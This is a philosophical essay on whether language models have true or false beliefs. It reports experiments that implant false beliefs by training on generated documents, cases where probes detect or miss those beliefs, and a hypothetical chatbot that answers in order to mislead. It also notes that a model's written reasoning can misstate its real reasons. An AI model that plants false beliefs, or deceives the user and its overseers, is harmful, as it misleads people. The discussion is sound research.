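In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to make Llama 3.3 70B believe something false. The first was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, for which they chose the most convincing of 20 candidates. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same general kind as Meng's. The third was to train the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the falsehood as true, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

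One of their 24 falsehoods was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that believes this should apply it in related tasks as well as repeat it, so the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The prompt and the documents usually made the model apply the falsehood in such tasks, but AlphaEdit did not.

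Slocum and colleagues challenged both the prompted model and the model trained on documents. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against it over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the falsehood, but the model trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained on documents in the same way, mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

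Belief was shallower when the falsehood contradicted basic science. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model believes the law has no simple answer, because its behaviour provides real evidence for both yes and no.

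Standard truth probes classified most of the falsehoods as true and the original facts as false, after the prompt as well as after the documents. This is a problem for using such probes to detect belief, because the prompted model often abandoned the same claims under pressure. One explanation is that the probes track what is true according to the text so far, somewhat as "In the story, Parliament sits beside Sydney Harbour" can be true. Stefan Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a sentence can change how a probe classifies it, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that the prompt did change the model's belief, but only until someone challenged it.

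Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller Llama model and added 20 unaltered facts. They then fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, searching for any direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. The probe exposed most of them, but it missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five dated before. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieved it. The probe had partly picked up a feature for how normal a text seems, and the generated documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

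### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

These experiments test one claim at a time, and the researchers choose the claim. Chalmers describes a more ambitious aim, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take a full description of what is happening inside a network and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. For a chatbot that has just received a question about Australia's capital, an imaginary log might contain these entries:

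| Attitude | Strength | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| goal | – | The user gets a correct answer. |
| judgement | 0.98 | Canberra is the capital of Australia. |
| goal | – | I output "Canberra". |

Nobody can produce such a log yet. A researcher would have to identify the concepts, the proposition they form, and the attitude to that proposition, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with the others.

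Researchers have made most progress with concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and only about 100 of them were active at once. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. (The unit also responded to some other bridges.)

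A list of active concepts is not a proposition, just as a list of a proposition's parts is not a proposition. Chalmers gives the example of the concepts *kill* and *humans*, which could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues moved from probing for concepts toward probing for propositions. They gave a model short texts about where people live and used one probe to find the names and another to find the countries. A third probe determined which name went with which country, relying on the finding that when a model connects two items, their vectors share values in a particular part of the activations. The researchers could then read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy without training a separate probe for Greg. This partly explains how a network could join the parts of a proposition,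 though Chalmers points out that the method works only for very regimented texts.

Identifying the complete proposition that a model represents does not settle whether the model believes it, supposes it or has it as a goal. A model may represent that Sydney is the capital because it believes this, because a user has asked what would follow if it were true, or because it is writing a story. Truth probes are suited to states like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals or suppositions. Confusing these attitudes matters in practice, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

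We should also look for beliefs and judgements in different places. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep, but judges it only when she considers it. Chalmers locates a network's lasting beliefs in its weights and its current judgements in its activations. Meng's edit and the 40,000 documents changed weights, while probes read activations, so their results are about different things. A log would probably have to leave out most lasting beliefs, because anyone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia arguably also believes that Canberra is the capital or snow is green, and so on without end.

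The reasoning that models write out is not a reliable log of this kind, though it comes in sentences and often mentions goals and probabilities. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that written reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer, and it also leaves out much of what happens in the network. To check whether a line of the reasoning is accurate, we would need an independent way to read the model's attitudes, which is what a thought logger was supposed to provide.

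Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He counts even a thermostat's representation of the temperature as a generalised propositional attitude, to avoid disputes about whether a machine has a mind. In this broad sense, a model could have an attitude to the proposition that Canberra is the capital even if it believes nothing in the way the pupil does. But Jakub Mácha denies that models contain propositions at all, and others doubt that the facts about a network determine a single correct log.

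## Applying both accounts to systems trained on text

Suppose users ask two chatbots for the capital of Australia. One outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the other "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The Canberra answer is true and the Sydney answer false on both a correspondence theory of sentences and an identity theory of thoughts. It is less clear what either theory implies about the chatbots.

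On the correspondence theory, the Canberra sentence is true because it matches how things are in Australia, and the Sydney sentence is false because it doesn't. The theory is easy to apply to a chatbot's output because, if the words have their ordinary meaning, it doesn't matter whether a teacher or a machine produced them. Applying the theory to the chatbot itself requires a belief as the truth-bearer, as in Russell's 1912 theory, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. Something in the network would then have to join Canberra to the property of being the capital, and researchers have only begun to investigate whether anything does.

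No published work seems to apply the identity theory to language models, so this application to the two chatbots is inferred from what the theory's defenders hold about people. If the chatbots believe what they output, the Canberra chatbot believes a thinkable that is a fact, with nothing further in Australia for the belief to match, while the Sydney chatbot believes a thinkable that is not a fact. If neither believes anything, their sentences can still express these thinkables, and the Canberra sentence is true in the same derivative way as the teacher's.

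The identity theory offers no way to tell a true belief from a false one. We couldn't detect that a thinkable is a fact by examining a network's activations or a pupil's mind. To find out whether it is a fact that Canberra is the capital, we have to find out whether Canberra is the capital. The correspondence theory doesn't supply a test either, so this is no reason to prefer it. But we shouldn't expect the identity theory to explain how a reliable model differs from an unreliable one.

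### Perception and testimony

McDowell wanted the identity theory to remove the appearance of a gap between thought and the world, and Engel connects McDowell's version of the theory with McDowell's views on perception. A tourist who sees that it is raining in Canberra takes in a fact, but a model trained only on text has never seen rain. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it can't observe either island. Bender and Koller concluded that its replies have no connection with what the two people are discussing.

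If taking in facts required perception, the pupil could not have taken in the fact that Canberra is the capital either, because she has never seen that it is. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out in 1992 that most of us have not examined "the actual geography of the world" for ourselves. We rely on testimony, or what other people tell us.

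McDowell's account of testimony is more favourable to text than the octopus example. Suppose a tourist asks a passer-by the way to the cathedral. The passer-by could be playing a practical joke, and the tourist can't prove that he isn't. According to McDowell, if the passer-by knows the way and tells her, she can still come to know it too. As with seeing, she can learn in this way that the cathedral is on the left only if it is on the left, so she has the fact itself and not just evidence that makes it likely. McDowell thinks writing can also give us reason to believe something. Even a single sentence on an isolated ancient relic gives its reader some reason, in his view, though one too weak for knowledge.

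Philosophers usually class McDowell with those who deny that a hearer needs separate evidence of a speaker's reliability. In *Situating Default Position inside the Space of Reasons*, Huang (2008) thinks this is only partly right, because for McDowell even trusting by default is a kind of reasoning. The "space of reasons" is Wilfrid Sellars's phrase for the practice of justifying what one says. A hearer who takes part in this practice need not investigate every speaker, but she must be responsive to signs that a particular speaker shouldn't be trusted.

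Basic training does not seem to meet the condition. It makes the next token more probable whether the text is an atlas, a novel or a confused forum post, and the model has no opportunity to withhold belief. When generated documents taught a model the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the model learned it in the same way that it had learned true claims. People believe forgeries too, but a careful reader can ask who wrote a document and why.

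A conversation comes closer to what McDowell describes. If a user pastes in an official report that names Canberra and an anonymous post that names Sydney, a capable model can prefer the report and give a reason. If its answer depends on that reason, and would therefore change if the report turned out to be a forgery, the model is doing much of what the tourist does. Text could therefore supply the contact with facts that McDowell wants, but only to a system that can weigh its sources. It remains disputed whether models respond to reasons or only to the patterns in which people give them.

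McDowell's remarks on memory also bear on models whose training has ended. He allows that someone who has not seen a newspaper for several days can still know who the president is, if the same person still holds office. How long she may rely on what she learned depends on the fact in question. A traveller returning to Britain after a long absence could reasonably assume that Churchill was still alive if she found no sign of national mourning, but a minor politician's death might have left no sign for her to notice. By this standard, a model can rely for years on what it learned about Australia's capital, because capitals seldom move, but should be much more cautious about the name of the prime minister.

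### What images and tools add

Suppose that Parliament moves to Sydney tomorrow and Sydney becomes the capital. A model with fixed weights and no access to news will keep producing the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", which will now be false. Its word "Canberra" will still refer to Canberra, but the change will have no way to affect its answer. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that debates about whether models' words have meaning leave open the separate question of whether such changes can affect a model's answers.

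Reynolds distinguishes two ways the facts can constrain an answer. One is inherited through training data. Mapmakers, teachers and editors corrected many mistakes before their texts were used for training, and the effects of those corrections can survive in the model. The other is a live route, such as a search or a sensor, which lets a new discrepancy affect the answer now. The inherited constraint depends on the purpose of the earlier corrections. Propagandists also revise their texts, but to make them more persuasive, and a model trained on propaganda inherits the effects of those revisions.

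The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a laboratory instrument that technicians regularly test against known standards, or from a model trained on many laboratory reports that produces the sort of number they contain. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases and may be true in both, but only the instrument's reading would have been different if the sample had contained more lead.

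Text can sometimes contain nearly all the information a system needs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, its predictions changed accordingly. Reynolds considers this the strongest case for what training on sequences can achieve, but a special one, because the moves of a game determine the position. By contrast, no amount of text from last year determines where Parliament will sit next year.

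Correcting a mistake takes more than a live route. Information about the target has to arrive, and the system has to register that something is wrong. The check must not repeat the original error. The discrepancy must be specific enough to guide a response, and the response has to improve the answer in time. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when its readings drift. If everyone ignores the alerts, all the conditions are met except the last, and the readings stay wrong.

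These conditions explain why different additions should help with different questions. A picture of a street can show a model that it is raining there now, which its training text could not. But the picture is not a calibrated measurement of the rain, and models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. A camera is almost useless for the question about the capital, since a city looks much the same the day after it stops being the capital. A web search is far better if the index is up to date and the passage it returns answers the question rather than just resembling it. Asking the model the same question ten times and taking the most common answer makes it more consistent, but all ten answers may share one mistake. Reynolds offers these contrasts as predictions for experiments to test, and they would fail if, for example, adding pictures improved every kind of answer equally.

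Adding a camera to a model would not by itself satisfy McDowell. His tourist takes in that it is raining, which she can also think, doubt and give as a reason. An image file gives a network a causal link with the weather, but the network takes in a fact only if it can have thoughts with that content. Perception could therefore connect a model's thoughts to the world if the model has thoughts, but it couldn't settle whether the model has any.

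### What an answer key can establish

Developers usually test whether a model's sentences are true by having a grader, often another program, compare each output with an answer key. If the key contains "Canberra", the Canberra chatbot gets a point and the Sydney chatbot doesn't. The key is itself a list of sentences, so the grader is comparing words with words, and the test only resembles a correspondence theory in practice. If the key had contained "Sydney", the false answer would have earned the point.

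FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how much this can matter. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The organisation released a corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42 per cent. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru matches that figure, listing 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, which leaves 338. Some corrections changed the problem and not only its answer. Scores then rose, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

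Errors in a test's answer key can make models' scores wrong without changing their ranking. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and no model's mistake matches a mistake in the key. A model that gives 80 true answers, including 8 of those 10, scores 72. A weaker model that gives 60 true answers, including 6 of the 10, scores 54. The better model still ranks first, but both scores understate how many questions the models answered correctly.

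A score measures only how often a model's outputs matched the answer key under particular conditions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis in which the same model scored from 74 to 80 per cent on a science test, depending on the settings. Another model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80 per cent when some companies ran it and below 40 when others did, partly because of empty or truncated replies. A truncated reply can lower the score even though it isn't a false belief and often isn't a false sentence either.

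We can do more than compare sentences with other sentences. The reviewers of FrontierMath found errors in its answer key by working on the mathematics. Similarly, someone who doubts a geography key can find out where Parliament meets. If truth were only agreement with the key, the reviewers would have had nothing to correct. Correspondence and identity theorists can both welcome this result, because both distinguish being true from agreeing with what somebody wrote down.

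Some tests have no answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to supply a proof or a disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But the computer can't check that the Lean version of a problem means the same as the mathematician's original. Somebody has to judge whether the two sentences express the same proposition, and those who hold that sentences are the truth-bearers had hoped to avoid that judgement.

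### Coherent text and coherent propositions

On a coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true if it fits together with others in the right way. Such a theory has some appeal for text-trained models because they have no direct access to the facts. Russell objected that a novel can be perfectly consistent without being true. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that language models don't achieve even this kind of coherence. Propositions cohere when they are logically compatible, whereas training makes tokens fit the surrounding text. "Sydney is the capital of Australia, and Parliament sits beside the harbour" reads smoothly, but that doesn't make it compatible with what the same model outputs about Canberra an hour later.

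Mácha separates this problem from the complaint that training texts contain falsehoods. A model trained only on truths could still combine them into a falsehood. From "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the largest city in Australia", it might produce "Sydney is the capital of Australia", whose words often occur together. Mácha thinks that models make such mistakes because they contain no propositions. He uses "proposition" to mean a separate unit that has a truth-value or a probability, that engineers could find and change on its own, and that training or design ties to something checkable.

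His best evidence comes from attempts to change a single fact in a model. Nicola De Cao and colleagues edited a model that had answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia, so that it correctly answered "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia, whereas a pupil who learns Namibia's capital doesn't become less sure of Russia's. The network evidently didn't store each fact in a separate place.

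Research with probes supports Mácha only in part. Probes succeed with simple facts, negated or not, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a network corresponds to a proposition. But the states they find often change with the wording or the subject, as Mácha would expect. He also concedes that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors, but he denies that they represent them as separate units.

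A believer may not need separate units. If neuroscientists discovered that the neurons storing the pupil's belief about Canberra also help store her belief about Windhoek, we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about either city. Mácha's definition describes a convenient way to store propositions. For Frege and most philosophers since, a proposition is what someone believes, however her brain stores it. The case for separate storage is an engineering one, since it might make a model more reliable and would certainly make it easier to correct.

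One of Mácha's claims about the network appears to be wrong. Chalmers looks for propositions in the middle layers, and Mácha objects, without citing a source, that developers create these layers' contents after basic training, by optimising and editing the model. But GPT-J had been through only basic training when Kevin Meng and colleagues traced the fact about the Eiffel Tower to one of its middle layers. Laubrock's probes also worked on models at that stage. Much of the information is therefore there before any later training.

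As a remedy, Mácha proposes giving each atomic proposition its own vector. He takes the term from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, where a proposition is atomic if its truth or falsity does not depend on that of any other. Such propositions are hard to find. If a country has only one capital, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can't both be true, so they can't both be atomic. Wittgenstein came to doubt the idea for a similar reason, because statements that give different degrees of the same quality exclude each other. Mácha knows this and presents independence as an ideal for designers to approach. Nobody has yet built such a model on a large scale.

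### Charity toward a machine

Mácha also argues from what models output, using Davidson's idea of radical interpretation. A radical interpreter must work out what a speaker means and believes without a dictionary or any other help. Suppose she notices that he accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. At the start she doesn't know what the sentence means or what he believes. If she knew that he believed it was raining, she could guess what the sentence meant, and if she knew what it meant, she could tell what he believed.

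Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and mostly consistent. He calls this the principle of charity. The interpreter can then take "Es regnet" to mean that it is raining and look for mistakes later. Davidson thinks interpretation requires this assumption, because if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or says anything.

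Suppose the Sydney chatbot also outputs that Sydney is on the coast and has a famous opera house. The principle of charity then leads us to interpret it as having many true beliefs about Sydney and one false one. If it instead outputs that Sydney lies inland, is smaller than Melbourne, and was built as a compromise between two rival cities, it makes more sense to interpret "Sydney" as its name for Canberra, in which case its answer about the capital was true. (Someone who thinks that a word's history fixes its reference will disagree, and say that nearly all of these sentences are false.) On Davidson's view, a chatbot can have a false belief about Sydney only if it also has many true ones.

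Mácha contends that models fail this test. He thinks their false statements are so pervasive that we can't interpret the models as having a largely true and consistent set of beliefs, so we have no right to attribute any beliefs to them. This would undermine Chalmers, who draws on David Lewis's version of radical interpretation. Lewis's interpreter may use all the physical facts about a speaker, including internal ones, and we can come close to having such facts for a neural network.

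Chalmers considers the objection that models are too unreliable to have beliefs, and replies that people also give many wrong answers. If a model consistently gives the same answer, this suggests a belief, which is true if the answer is right and false if it is wrong. On this view, a chatbot that always names Sydney as Australia's capital is mistaken. If a model's answer depends on the prompt, it has no stable belief on that subject, and we might describe it as we describe people who half believe something.

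Mácha answers that people make mistakes against a background of reasons, whereas a model produces truths and falsehoods by the same statistical mechanism. The claim about models is true, but a person also forms true and false beliefs with the same brain, so a shared mechanism doesn't show that reasons are absent.

The argument from charity also depends on how often models are wrong. Mácha gives no overall rate, and any such rate would vary greatly with the questions. In one recent case, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on mathematics at the limits of current knowledge. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them a day later and revised fourteen others. These seventeen are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the share with errors may be much higher, because OpenAI warned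 that some unverified results could be wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found only one with a computer-checked proof. The manuscripts are also not a typical sample of a model's output, but they don't look like the work of a system that is wrong about nearly everything.

The withdrawn manuscripts also bear on Mácha's claims about reasons. A wrong sign invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. The error could spread because one result served as a reason for others, as it does when a human mathematician makes a slip. Mácha could reply that this structure belongs to the text and not the model, but he would then need evidence from inside the model, which falsehoods in its output would not provide.

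Using Davidson to explain hallucination also creates a tension. Mácha describes hallucinations as false statements, but according to Davidson, a creature we can't interpret charitably says nothing, so it can't say anything false. Mácha could answer that the sentences are false in English whatever the model believes, much as Stone and Stojnić hold. A failure of charity would then count against the model having beliefs, but its sentences could still be true or false.

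### More than one interpretation

Even a system that passes the test of charity might have no single set of beliefs. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is one there is the other. He argued that either translation would fit everything the speakers say, given suitable changes to the translation of other words.

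The 2026 conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies this to Chalmers's plan to log a model's thoughts. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique list of thoughts to recover. The log would then reflect its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

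We can say that the Canberra chatbot believes Canberra is the capital and wants to inform the user, or that it believes Sydney is the capital and wants to mislead her. Both interpretations predict the same answer. A bet would not settle which is right, because we could keep the second by supposing that the chatbot also wants to lose. Smolin and Wilder's method of telling a model which outcomes count as good makes such suppositions less plausible, but it works only if the model adopts the goals it is given. Evidence from inside the network could also help, though more than one direction in the activations may fit the same data.

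Davidson was not much troubled by indeterminacy. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without conflict. The comparison fits "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fairly well, but not the two interpretations of the chatbot, because one gives it a true belief about the capital and the other a false one. To exclude the second, we need a reason to prefer an interpretation with simple, honest motives, which is easier to find for a pupil in an exam than for a system trained to please.

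A correspondence theorist who takes English sentences as truth-bearers can ignore indeterminacy, provided that the words on the screen have their usual meaning. But an identity theorist who wants to say that what the chatbot believes is a fact must first know which thinkable it believes. This is especially hard on the Fregean version, because thinking of Canberra as the capital differs from thinking of it as the city where Parliament sits. We may never be able to tell from a model's answers which it is doing, and if Quine is right, the same is true of the pupil's answers.
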